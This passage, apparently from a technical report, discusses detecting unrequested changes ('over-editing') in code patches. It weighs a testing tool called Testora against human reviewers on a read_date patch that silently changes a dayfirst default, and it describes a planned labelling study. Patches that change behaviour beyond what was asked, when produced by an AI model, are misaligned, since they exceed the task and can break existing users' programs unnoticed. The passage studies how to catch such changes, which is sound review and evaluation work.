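| Pruning with tests | Nowhere | Blocks that no available test needs | Unneeded code that a test protects | About one test run per block, and 10.9% of patches broken |

For the read_date patch, Testora would probably detect the new default for dayfirst, since an ordinary date with slashes is enough to reveal it. It would detect the trimmed "Z" only if one of its programs used a date ending in "Z". A reviewer could easily spot the unused file, but might not realize how the new default affects existing programs. Running a tool first and giving its examples to the reviewer would cover more than using either alone.

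A careful reader can't always decide whether an edit was asked for, as Wang and colleagues found when an issue didn't cover the relevant detail. Goel and colleagues have prepared a study in which people will read the issue and label 80 code blocks as "required", "over-editing" or "unsure". As a first step, two language models labelled the blocks, and they disagreed on eight.
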